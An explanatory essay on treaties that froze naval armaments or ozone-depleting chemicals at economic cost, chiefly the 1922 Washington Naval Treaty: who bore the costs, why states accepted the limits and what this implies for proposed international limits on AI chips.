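# Treaties that froze stocks or production at economic cost, and what they imply for limits on AI chips

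## What is a costly treaty freeze, and when would a state accept one?

A costly treaty freeze is an agreement by states to cap what they own or make, even though they lose money, industry or power by doing so. The leading naval states accepted one on battleships in 1922, and most of the world later accepted one on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles, and some governments have taken money to stop producing something. Researchers now propose a similar limit on the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Whether states would agree to it depends partly on why they agreed to the earlier limits.

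### Terms

The simplest kind of limit is a *stock cap*, which limits how much of something a state may hold at one time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, UK Treaty Series, 1924) capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States could replace its old ones only up to a total of 525,000 tons.

A *production freeze* instead caps yearly output at a fixed level. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with a freeze on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 2A of the text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) required each producing country to keep its output at or near the 1986 level. The two kinds of limit affect durable goods differently. A navy under a stock cap stays the same size, while one limited to launching four ships a year keeps growing until old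 ships retire as fast as new ones arrive.

The *baseline* here is 1986, the year against which the parties measure a freeze or a cut. A baseline can also be an average. For developing countries, UNEP's *Article 5* gives the CFC baseline as the average of 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that is lower. A country that expects a freeze can raise its output in the baseline years and so get a higher limit. The per-person ceiling limited how much a country could gain this way.

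A *phase-down* is a dated series of cuts below the frozen level, and a phase-down that ends at zero is a phase-out. Industrial countries had to cut CFC output to 25 per cent of the baseline in 1994 and to zero in 1996. The protocol's later schedule for hydrofluorocarbons, a newer family of coolants, does not reach zero. For one large group of developing countries, it ends at 20 per cent of the baseline in 2045. Developing countries with low CFC use also had a *grace period*, ten extra years before the same limits applied to them.

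Substitutes and side payments can make a freeze easier to accept. A *substitute* is anything the treaty leaves unlimited that can do part of the limited item's job. The Washington treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so a navy short of battleships could build more cruisers. A *side payment* is money, technology, trade access or a concession on another matter, offered to win a state's consent. The Montreal parties created a Multilateral Fund for this purpose, and under UNEP's *Article 10* it covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying.

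### Who bears the cost

A freeze can cause losses for the treasury, the industry that makes the limited product, and the product's users. Cancelling a battleship saves the treasury money, minus the expense of breaking up any unfinished hull. The shipyard and the armour works lose an order, and the navy has a weaker fleet. A limit on a refrigerant has little effect on the treasury, but chemical firms lose sales and refrigerator owners pay for new equipment or more expensive refrigerant.

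A national total does not show these differences. A treaty may leave a country better off overall and still close the main employer in a port town. People who stand to lose a great deal usually lobby harder than the many who stand to gain a little. How the loss is divided between industry and users also depends on price. A freeze makes the restricted product scarce, so buyers bid up the price, and manufacturers still allowed to produce may recover much of what they lost in volume by charging customers more.

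The historical cases differ most in whether the limited good costs a government money or earns revenue. Governments pay for warships and missiles, so limiting them can save money. One of the two aims in the Washington treaty's preamble is "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Refrigerants earn revenue, so limiting them means losing income, with no budget saving to offset it.

AI chips are mostly comparable to the refrigerants. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, and *AI compute* is the calculating capacity that a stock of such chips supplies. In a single quarter of 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer, took in $107.6 billion from its data-centre business and earned a net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation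 of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting the scale of AI training and gathering the chips into monitored facilities. They concede that this would forgo useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

### Cost compared with what?

The cost of a freeze to a state is the gap between what it does under the treaty and what it would have done without one. Its current stock or production is a poor guide to that gap. Suppose two states own 100 missiles each and agree to stop at 100. If the first had planned to build another 100 and the second had planned to build none, the freeze is costly only for the first.

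A freeze costs more when growth is fast. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in a year. A freeze that held those sales at the previous year's level would have looked almost free when it was signed, but a year later it would have ruled out more than half of the company's data-centre business. Conversely, a deep cut can cost little if the state was going to scrap the equipment anyway.

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) turned this test into a measure in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, where they call a treaty deep to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They judge the first Soviet-American missile agreement of 1972 shallow by that standard. It froze the number of land-based intercontinental launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those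 already under construction.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues use one of two stand-ins, the situation when the treaty was signed or the trend in the years before. They admit that both are crude. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War look deep on either measure. But the earlier trend was that of the Soviet Union, which soon collapsed and might have given up many of those weapons without any treaty.

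### The acceptance condition

With cost defined this way, a simple test gives the circumstances in which a state gains by signing:

A + R + P + S > V

V is the value of what the state gives up, compared with what it would otherwise have done. A is the spending it avoids. R is the value to it of the other parties' restraint, including the benefit of averting any shared danger. P is the side payment it receives, which is negative if the state pays. S is the part of the loss that substitutes recover.

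R is the hardest of these to estimate. A government can look up the cost of a battleship, but to judge how much safer it is when a rival has one fewer, it has to guess about wars that may never happen.

In a hypothetical country, chemical firms plan to double their output of a harmful gas. Over ten years, the expansion would be worth $14 billion to the country, with $10 billion in profits and $4 billion in cheaper cooling for households. A treaty forbids the expansion. By signing, the country saves $1 billion in planned subsidies for new plants, gains $5 billion in better health because other countries hold back too, and recovers $5 billion through its firms' sales of a replacement gas.

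| $ billion over ten years | No side payment | Side payment of 4 | Side payment of 4, but others would hold back anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided spending (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Others' restraint (R) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Side payment (P) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Recovered by substitutes (S) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total gain | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Value given up (V) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Does signing pay? | No | Yes | No |

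Without a payment, the country would lose a net $3 billion by joining, so it stays out. With a payment of $4 billion, it would join. If its restraint is worth $9 billion to the other states, any payment between $3 billion and $9 billion leaves both sides better off, and they will negotiate over the amount. No deal is possible if the others value its restraint at only $2 billion, because they won't pay enough to cover its loss.

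The last column shows why R should include only restraint that depends on this country joining. If the other countries would limit the gas anyway, this one gets the $5 billion benefit whether or not it joins, and the payment needed to bring it in rises from just over $3 billion to just over $8 billion.

The other parties can also make it expensive to stay out, for instance by refusing to trade in the gas with non-members. If exclusion would cost the country $3 billion, the necessary payment falls back to a little over $5 billion. India had both incentives to join the Montreal Protocol. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it resisted at first and signed in 1992, with payments on offer and its potential export market shrinking.

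### Why joining has to pay

Firms in the same country can rely on a court to uphold their contracts, but no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries. Barrett starts from this fact in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, an economist's account of why environmental treaties succeed or fail. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that no country can gain by staying out and no party can gain by failing to carry the treaty out (Barrett 1998, *A Theory of International Cooperation*).

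Treaties usually rely on the threat that if one country defects, the others will stop restraining themselves too. That threat works only if the others would carry it out, and a small version of Barrett's model shows how easily it fails. In the model, restraint costs a country 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. A country acting alone would lose 6, so it would not restrain itself.

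If three countries all restrain, each receives 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the other two would receive only 8 for their 10, so they give up too. The country that left then gets nothing instead of 2, so it has reason to stay. With four countries, full cooperation is worth 6 to each. But if one leaves, the other three still gain 2 each by continuing, so they do. The country that left receives 12 and pays nothing, which is better than the 6 it would get by staying. Full membership therefore cannot last, even though it is worth three times as much to each country as it was with three members.

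Barrett's general result is also that many countries can sustain full cooperation by such a treaty only when the total gains from it are small. The model treats all countries as identical, though Barrett grants they are not, and it leaves open how much partial cooperation might achieve. The result applies most strongly to agreements with many members. Two states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can much more credibly threaten to answer cheating with cheating.

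Barrett makes two further points that qualify the invented example. First, the worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty large enough to keep countries in will also deter lesser violations. Second, side payments alone add very little, because somebody has to make sure the payers pay. Barrett argues that the payments under the Montreal Protocol shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to finance poor countries' cuts. Barrett thinks the protocol's trade restrictions deterred countries from staying out, and the payments made those restrictions fair to impose.

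### What a good record can hide

States keep most of the treaties they sign, even though there is little punishment for breaking them. In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded that enforcement hardly matters, and that violations come mostly from vague wording, weak administrations or economic upheaval. Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is high but reject that conclusion. They argue that most treaties require states to make only "modest departures from what they would have ..." anyway, so states have little to gain by cheating and there is little need to punish it.

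They compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsal time has done any harm. She finds no more mistakes than in a district that kept its rehearsals, but the orchestra with less practice may have chosen easier pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to join, so a good compliance record may only show that they chose treaties that were easy to keep.

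One model quantifies this argument for two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent on each other and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal, so deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation. A cut of 5 per cent requires a threat of two rounds of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, given the value the model assigns to future gains.

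The main hazard in using past freezes as a guide is that even perfect compliance doesn't show whether states accepted a real sacrifice or only promised what they had already decided to do. Downs and colleagues argue that states did the latter in the early Montreal Protocol, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. Barrett (2005), in *Environment and Statecraft*, agrees that most environmental treaties fail to change behaviour much but counts Montreal among the few that succeed. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since the limits of the 1990s were far stricter than the first freeze.

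The Washington treaty is at the other end of the scale. Downs and colleagues report that arms control specialists consider it both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most violations. This is some evidence that its limits burdened the states that signed it.

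## What did the Washington Naval Treaty limit, and who bore the cost?

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. American and Japanese yards were still building new battleships that week, so the treaty had to settle which ships each navy could keep, what would happen to the rest and when building could start again. It saved governments a lot of money, but shipyards and armour makers lost most of their warship work.

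### Ships to keep

Article II named the capital ships that each country could keep. The United States could keep 18, Britain 22, and Japan, France and Italy ten each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those still under construction. Under Article III, all five countries gave up their building programmes, except for replacements that the treaty allowed.

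| | Named ships | Tonnage of named ships | Limit on replacement ships (Article IV) | Limit on aircraft carriers (Article VII) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The limits in the last two columns are in standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Ships already complete kept the tonnage ratings of their own navies, which measured displacement in different ways, so the totals for the named ships are only roughly comparable with the limits or with one another. The totals for Japan, France and Italy are also in metric tons, which are slightly lighter than the treaty's 2,240-pound ton.

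Article IV capped the total tonnage of replacement ships. Britain could therefore keep a fleet that started out about 55,000 tons above its cap, by the ships' existing ratings, but the ships that eventually replaced them had to fit under it. The limits for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. On the same scale, France and Italy had about 1.67 each.

The treaty allowed exceptions to its named lists. The United States could finish two more battleships of the West Virginia class, but then had to scrap the older North Dakota and Delaware. Britain could build two entirely new ships, which became HMS Nelson and HMS Rodney, but had to scrap four existing ships when the new ones were ready. Britain had begun no capital ships since the end of the First World War, while American and Japanese yards had kept building, using design lessons from the war. France and Italy could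 start some replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931.

Articles V and VI limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches. At the maximum size, Article IV's tonnage totals allowed 15 replacement ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Britain's HMS Hood exceeded the limit at 41,200 tons but stayed in service because it was on the treaty's list of ships Britain could keep.

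The rules for aircraft carriers, then a new kind of ship, were looser. A navy could replace any carrier it already had, whatever its age, because Article VIII classed them all as experimental. Article IX limited new carriers to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total, and could make them from hulls it would otherwise have to scrap. This reduced the waste on half-built ships. The opening American proposal would have scrapped six unfinished battlecruisers, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The US Navy eventually scrapped four, which fits the two conversions Article IX allowed.

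Several other articles closed loopholes. No country could build an oversized warship for a foreign customer or transfer one of its own warships to another navy. In peacetime, the only preparation it could make to arm merchant ships was to stiffen their decks to take guns. A refit could add up to 3,000 tons to a capital ship to protect it from aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions it could not change the side armour or main guns. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but countries had to tell one another the size of each replacement ship and the dates on which they authorised, started and finished it.

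### Scrapping and the building holiday

A government could dispose of a surplus ship by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a gunnery target, though it could keep only one target ship at a time. First it had to make the ship useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition, range-finders and wireless sets, and either the engines or both the side armour and the conning tower. For most surplus ships, this first stage had to be finished within six months of the treaty coming into force, and the whole job within eighteen months.

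Those periods began on 17 August 1923, when all five countries had ratified the treaty, a year and a half after signing it. By December 1922, Britain had already sold eight capital ships for breaking and started to dismantle eight more, according to a British Embassy statement in *Scrapping of Capital Ships*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. When the eighteen-month period ended, Time reported that the US Navy had scrapped and sold a long list of old and unfinished ships.

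In the United States, building stopped within days of the signing. The battleship Washington was nearly 76 per cent complete when workers in Camden, New Jersey, stopped building it on 8 February 1922. The Navy used the hull for weapons tests and sank it in November 1924, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*.

The treaty also created a building holiday. Apart from the British, French and Italian exceptions, no country could start a capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was twenty years old, and could start building the replacement when the old ship was seventeen. A navy could immediately replace a ship lost by accident. The treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and a country had to give two years' notice to leave.

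For the shipyards, the holiday added a production freeze to the stock cap. A fleet of 15 ships that each last twenty years needs three new ships every four years, so a cap alone would eventually have given American and British yards a small but steady flow of work. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a history of Britain's private warship builders, points out that little of that work was due in the 1920s. Most of the larger British ships had entered service between 1915 and 1917 and would probably have lasted into the 1930s. In the 1920s, then, the yards mainly lost the extra building that an arms race would have brought.

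### What governments saved

Leo Amery, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, presented the new naval budget on 16 March 1922 (Hansard, 1922). A draft from the previous July had totalled £81.2 million, including about £11.75 million for the first full year of work on four new battlecruisers. Other ships would have followed them.

With the treaty signed, the Admiralty needed only £721,000 that year for the two permitted battleships, so it saved just over £11 million. Scrapping twelve older ships meant it needed 2,700 fewer men and saved another £250,000. Amery called these the only savings that followed directly from the treaty. Together they came to about 14 per cent of the draft budget.

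The Admiralty then cut a further £3.9 million because it judged that the Washington agreements had made the world safer. This brought the savings Amery credited to the conference to over £15.2 million. Most of the job losses came from this second round of cuts. The navy was to shrink from 118,000 officers and men to 98,000, and the dockyards were to lose more than 10,000 workers, with the highest dismissal rate at Rosyth in Scotland. Amery set aside £3 million for payments and pensions to the people who had to leave.

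Some of these cuts might have come without a treaty, because the Treasury would have pressed for savings whatever happened in Washington. A committee under Sir Eric Geddes, asked by the government to find savings in all departments, had already proposed cutting £21 million from the same draft, not counting any effect of the conference. A third of that was to come from removing 35,000 naval posts that the committee considered surplus. Amery called the surplus "a statistical delusion" and accepted only about £3 million in administrative savings of the kind the committee had proposed.

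The longer record of naval spending supports this caution. By Miller's figures, spending fell from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £80.8 million in 1921–22, before the treaty could have had much effect. It dropped to £56.2 million the next year and stayed between £52 million and £60 million for the rest of the decade. About three quarters of the fall between 1919–20 and 1922–23 therefore came before the treaty's first full budget. The treaty probably mattered more for keeping spending down afterwards, since the battlecruiser programme would have pushed it up again.

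In 1926 William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the Commons that the four battlecruisers would have cost about £30 million to build, and that Britain had saved all but about £2 million of this (Hansard, 1926). Each would also have cost roughly £500,000 a year to run. But part of the £28 million went on the battleships Nelson and Rodney, whose contract prices the Admiralty would not disclose (Hansard, 1923).

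Scrapping old ships saved much less. Britain scrapped twenty under the treaty, but none had been in full commission, and those in reserve had cost about £100,000 a year each, so the saving was at most about £2 million a year.

The United States had spent far more on its unfinished ships before it stopped. *Ships Scrapped*, a 1924 article in the New Zealand newspaper Press, gave the Navy Department's figures. Seven battleships and four battlecruisers would have cost $462 million in total, of which the government had already spent $154 million, so stopping avoided $308 million. Officials expected the scrapping programme to cost $25 million, including the cost of cancelling contracts, and the scrap from all the ships, old and new, had brought in only $1.4 million. The net saving on construction was about $280 million, and almost everything already spent on the hulls was lost.

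That figure relies on an estimate for unfinished ships, but it agrees with the National WWII Museum's statement that the American cuts would save hundreds of millions of dollars. Amery forecast that the naval powers together would save hundreds of millions of pounds over ten years. His forecast is harder to check because it depends on how long the arms race would have continued and how many ships each country could have afforded.

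The navy was a heavier burden for Japan than for Britain. In 1924–25, after the cuts, it still took about 15 per cent of Japan's national spending, compared with about 7 per cent of Britain's, according to Bridgeman's figures in Hansard (1925). The comparison is rough. One MP objected that interest on Britain's national debt raised its total spending and made the navy's share look small, and the Japanese figure left out a special war fund. But Japan had stopped work on eight capital ships, and finishing them would have strained its budget further.

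### What shipyards and steel firms lost

A battleship order gave work to steel firms as well as to the shipyard. A handful of these firms, several of them in Sheffield, made the armour and heavy shells. One company chairman estimated that the city had made about 70 per cent of the armour for British warships before the First World War. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* uses the records of four of these firms to trace how the treaty affected them.

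The Admiralty ordered its four battlecruisers in October 1921, when about 40,000 people in Sheffield were out of work. John Brown, which had steelworks in the city and a shipyard at Clydebank, received orders for one of the ships and for 9,700 tons of armour, which it hoped would keep its armour plant running for two years. Cammell Laird proposed to spend £250,000 on modernising its own plant. The Admiralty suspended the orders in November, during the conference, and Cammell Laird dropped its plan a month later. By November, the Scottish firm Beardmore had received £4.2 million of orders but had carried out only £11,000 worth.

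One of John Brown's directors argued that work on the ships should continue until the outcome was certain, as it had in the United States and Japan, but the Admiralty did not restart it. Britain wasted only about £2 million on its cancelled ships, in large part because it stopped so early, while the United States had already spent $154 million.

Makers of armour and shells could do little else with their equipment. Cammell Laird's chairman said in 1920 that its armour plant was useless for any other purpose, and Hadfields had some £500,000 invested in shell-making machinery that it could not adapt to commercial work. Before the war, Cammell Laird had considered its armour shops empty if they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year. By 1929 they had perhaps a couple of hundred tons. Cammell Laird stopped paying dividends in 1923 and had not resumed them when it merged its steelworks with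 those of Vickers in 1929. John Brown missed its dividend in 1926 for the first time in fifty years.

The shipyards did little better. According to Miller, they started only two capital ships, Nelson and Rodney, between the signing of the treaty and September 1931. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, but Britain built just 19 in that period, and private yards received only nine of the orders. These orders were also worth much less to the yards, since a cruiser cost about a fifth as much as Hood. British warship output averaged less than 20,000 tons a year from 1920 until rearmament began in 1936, compared with 135,000 tons a year in the five years before the First World War.

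Miller also states that the treaty removed 94 per cent of outstanding naval orders by value. The percentage is based on two sums that match Amery's budgets for a single year's work: nearly £12 million for the old ships and £721,000 for the new ones, Nelson and Rodney. It overstates the permanent loss because most of the spending on the new ships came later.

The industry had other problems besides the treaty. The Sheffield firm Firth had closed its shell shops for lack of orders in October 1920, and that year John Brown had no further use for its armour department. Merchant shipbuilding boomed after the war and then collapsed. By the end of 1923, almost a third of British shipyard workers had no job, and by 1926 a cargo ship that had cost over £250,000 in 1920 was on offer for under £60,000. For decades, regular naval orders had kept the specialist yards in business through slumps in merchant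 work, but the treaty took most of those orders away just as the yards needed them.

Some firms tried other products. Beardmore made cars, motorcycles, locomotives and aircraft, but was losing significant sums by 1924 and collapsed in 1930. Cammell Laird had more success with railway carriages, though the profits were too small to rescue the parent company.

### Who received compensation?

British builders received some compensation for the cancelled battlecruisers. In March, Amery explained in Hansard (1922) that the early payments were mostly for gun mountings of a type also needed for the new ships Nelson and Rodney. By 10 April the Admiralty had paid £935,218, all but about £60,000 of it for material it could use in those two ships, according to a later answer in Hansard (1922). It was still negotiating the remaining compensation. Bridgeman's figures suggest a final bill of about £2 million.

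A few firms also received money for lost profits and overheads. The Admiralty told Parliament in December that it paid only where close examination had proved a legal claim, and it refused to publish the sums (Hansard, 1922). The £2 million spent on all four ships was less than half the value of the orders that Beardmore alone had lost. Beardmore's lost profit was smaller than the value of those orders, much of which would have gone on wages and materials.

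American builders also had a claim to compensation for their broken contracts. The Navy Department combined this compensation with the cost of destroying the ships in its $25 million estimate, so the builders' share is unclear.

In Japan, the reported help for the shipyards was other work. The order to stop building capital ships affected 27,000 men, but Admiral Okada, the head of naval construction, called the stoppage temporary. The navy planned to start its 1924 and 1925 programmes of smaller vessels immediately, according to Papers Past's *Japan and America*. Japan also borrowed money to pay gratuities to the officers and men it discharged because of the treaty. It is uncertain whether Japan paid its shipbuilders for the cancelled ships.

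Compensation for a broken contract did not make up for the ten years in which an armour plant would have no battleship orders. In 1922 Cammell Laird's chairman asked for a subsidy to cover those years, but armour makers did not get one until 1925. By then the Admiralty had reason to want the plants kept open, because it expected to need heavy armour again in 1931. Britain had five armour plants, and an MP pointed out in Parliament that one plant could make all the armour its cruisers would need until then (Hansard, 1926).

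Under the 1925 agreement, the armour makers kept their plant and skilled staff ready, and the Admiralty promised to buy armour only from them. *Continuity and Change* reports subsidies that year of £86,000 each to Vickers and Armstrong, £49,078 to John Brown and £41,365 to Cammell Laird. The total, about £262,000, was roughly half of what one of the cancelled battlecruisers would have cost to run for a year.

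Bridgeman described the arrangement differently. According to another exchange in Hansard (1926), each manufacturer had a share of the orders, at prices that reflected the extra cost of making small quantities. In Hansard (1927), Bridgeman insisted that the Admiralty paid only for armour it had ordered. The two accounts are consistent if the higher prices included the subsidy. Either way, the government spent a small part of its savings on keeping capacity that it could not use at the time.

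In the later 1920s the leading private shipyards also raised prices by forming a cartel, the Warshipbuilders' Committee, which fixed prices for the few warships the Admiralty still ordered. The British government, which had signed the treaty, paid these higher prices.

### The bill when rearmament began

Britain ordered its next battleships, the five of the King George V class, under the rearmament programme that started in 1936. Miller estimates that these five ships were worth almost as much to private firms as the whole naval programme from February 1922 to September 1931. By then the industry was smaller. Vickers and Armstrong had merged their arms businesses in 1927, and Firth had taken over John Brown's Sheffield steelmaking in 1930.

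The firms could rebuild workshops more easily than they could replace experienced workers. Admiral Beatty, the head of the navy, had warned in 1920 that workers with special warship skills were already dispersing. According to *Continuity and Change*, procurement officers worried most about losing research and production specialists, along with the firms' records and traditions.

Miller concludes that British warship building in the 1930s was slower and more expensive than it could have been, and mainly blames the Cabinet for taking too long to act on advice about bottlenecks. The treaty contributed by removing a decade of battleship work, but so did the slump in merchant shipping. Some of the years with little work came after the building holiday was due to end.

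In the 1920s, the savings went to taxpayers, while discharged sailors, dockyard workers, steelworkers and shareholders bore most of the losses. Few of them received close to full compensation. Taxpayers later lost some of the savings because the shipbuilders' cartel survived the lean years and made large profits from rearmament, until the Admiralty shut it down in 1941.

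## Why did the naval powers accept the limits, and why did Japan leave?

Britain, the United States and Japan all wanted to avoid the cost of a battleship race. Britain thought it would lose, and the United States could win, but its voters did not want to pay. Japan's navy minister thought his country could not keep up, and he accepted a smaller fleet in return for a ban on new American and British bases near Japan. Many of his officers resented the deal, and twelve years later the navy persuaded the government to end it.

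### Britain feared finishing third

In 1921 Britain still had the largest fleet, though many of its ships were becoming obsolete. Nakatani (2021) reports in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* that the Japanese delegation put the existing naval strength of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5. Britain accepted equality with the United States despite this lead because it expected to fall to third place if all three countries kept building.

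Over the winter of 1920–21, the British government reluctantly decided to match American and Japanese building if talks failed, as the historian John Maurer explains in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, compared the prospect of a new naval race with the one against Germany before 1914. Winston Churchill, one of his ministers, wanted about four new capital ships a year for four or five years. The foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that a failed conference would force Britain into a global arms race, according to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*.

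Equality in capital ships also left Britain free to build the cruisers that guarded the long sea routes of its empire. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) concludes that the naval treaties let Britain hand supremacy to the United States gracefully while calling it parity. In the acceptance condition, V was fairly small for Britain because it expected to lose much of its lead anyway.

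Admiral Beatty, the head of the navy, was less willing to accept the limits. He wanted new battleships that used the lessons of the war, and he warned that idle shipyards would be unable to rearm the country when the building holiday ended. Lloyd George's government was ready to overrule him. Britain got the battleships Nelson and Rodney mainly because Japan insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a powerful ship it had hurried to finish, and the treaty made exceptions for Britain and the United States to balance it.

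### The United States could win but did not want to pay

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed adding more than fifty major warships to the American fleet, enough to overtake the Royal Navy. The economy then fell into a deep recession, and voters turned against military spending. Warren Harding, who won the presidency in 1920, saw arms limitation as a popular cause, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy.

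Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a detailed plan that already included the building holiday, the scrapping of unfinished ships and the 5:5:3 ratio. He was offering to give up ships from the 1916 programme that the US Navy's senior advisers had wanted to finish first.

The United States also backed its offer with the threat of a naval race. Harding had told Hughes to talk patiently at first but, if the others refused, to answer "God damn you, it's a race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Congress might have refused to fund that race, but London and Tokyo could not count on that, and American yards were already building the ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that British and Japanese leaders also feared losing American help in reviving the world economy.

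### Why Japan wanted 70 per cent and took 60

Japan's navy had aimed for 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. The historian Sadao Asada, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, traces the figure to the planners' assumption that an attacking American fleet, which would have to cross the Pacific to fight near Japan, would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet.

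By that rule, Japan was safe with anything above two thirds of American strength. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, too little to attack with confidence, but at 60 per cent it would be 67 per cent stronger. The ten-point difference therefore seemed to decide whether Japan would win or lose. American planners used much the same arithmetic and so insisted on 60, which meant that no treaty ratio (a fixed proportion between the parties' permitted stocks) could satisfy both navies.

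Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister, led the country's delegation. He had designed the "eight-eight" programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but in February 1919 he admitted to a parliamentary committee that Japan could not compete with the United States. The First World War had convinced him that victory in a long war depended on industry and trade, and that a country should therefore keep only the peacetime forces its economy could support. He saw the essence of national defence as avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy.

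His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, drew the opposite lesson. He thought American industry could quickly build a large fleet once a war began, whatever the peacetime ratio, so Japan needed to start with a strong fleet and win early. He also believed that every sovereign country had a right to equality, so he saw even 70 per cent as a concession.

The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, overruled Kato Kanji. Before the conference, the minister had ignored a naval committee's resolution that Japan absolutely required 70 per cent. By the time Kato Kanji wired a dissent to the naval staff in Tokyo without his knowledge, the minister had already used a private channel to win over the government and Fleet Admiral Togo, the navy's most revered officer. The prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, welcomed the treaty because he wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on infrastructure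 and education. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Kato Kanji shouted in tears that, for him, war with America had begun.

### The ban on Pacific bases

In return for the lower ratio, Kato Tomosaburo asked for a limit on bases. Article XIX of the treaty banned new fortifications on many American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific. The United States could not turn Guam or the Philippines into strong forward bases, so a fleet sent against Japan would have to fight far from secure repairs and supplies.

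The ban gave Japan added security in return for accepting the limits. It applied to Japanese islands too, but it helped Japan more because the likely battlefield was close to its home ports. It also made each Japanese battleship more valuable, since a fleet with 60 per cent of American strength is more effective against an enemy without a nearby base.

The United States gave up little in this concession. Hughes believed that Congress would not fund major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, according to The National Interest. The United States could still develop Hawaii, and Britain could still fortify Singapore. Some Americans still thought the United States had conceded too much. An April 1922 article, reproduced in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, called the argument over the ratio a "cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. Maurer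 agrees that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, at least at the start of a war.

### The wider bargain

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and the United States wanted the alliance to end. Under a 5:5:3 ratio, the two allies together would have had eight units of battleship strength to America's five. Canada also worried that the alliance would damage its relations with the United States. Australia and New Zealand feared Japanese expansion, though the alliance gave them some protection.

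The Four-Power Treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese Alliance. The United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's possessions in the Pacific. Japan lost Britain as a formal ally but kept a place among the leading powers, and the American navy no longer had to plan against the British and Japanese fleets at once.

The Nine-Power Treaty dealt with China, where the other eight signatories all had special privileges. They promised not to expand these or seek new exclusive rights. In separate talks with China, Japan agreed to settle a dispute over the Shantung peninsula, which it had occupied in 1914. Together, by making war less likely, the agreements made it easier for each government to accept a smaller fleet. But the promises about China were vague, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 undermined the political settlement several years before the naval limits expired.

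### What American codebreakers learned

While Hughes was bargaining, Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office, funded by the State Department and the Army, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. It broke the Japanese code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. Hughes therefore knew the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept.

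*The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the US National Security Agency, credits the telegrams with helping American negotiators hold Japan to that minimum. It also calls their value mixed, because some translations arrived after newspapers had reported the same news. According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo decided as soon as he heard Hughes's proposal that Japan must accept it. The codebreakers probably helped Hughes avoid an unnecessary concession, but the treaty did not depend on them.

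### Competition moved to other ships

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. France had given up its demand for as many battleships as Japan, and it refused to also accept limits on smaller ships. Navies soon began to design cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons, so the maximum became the standard size.

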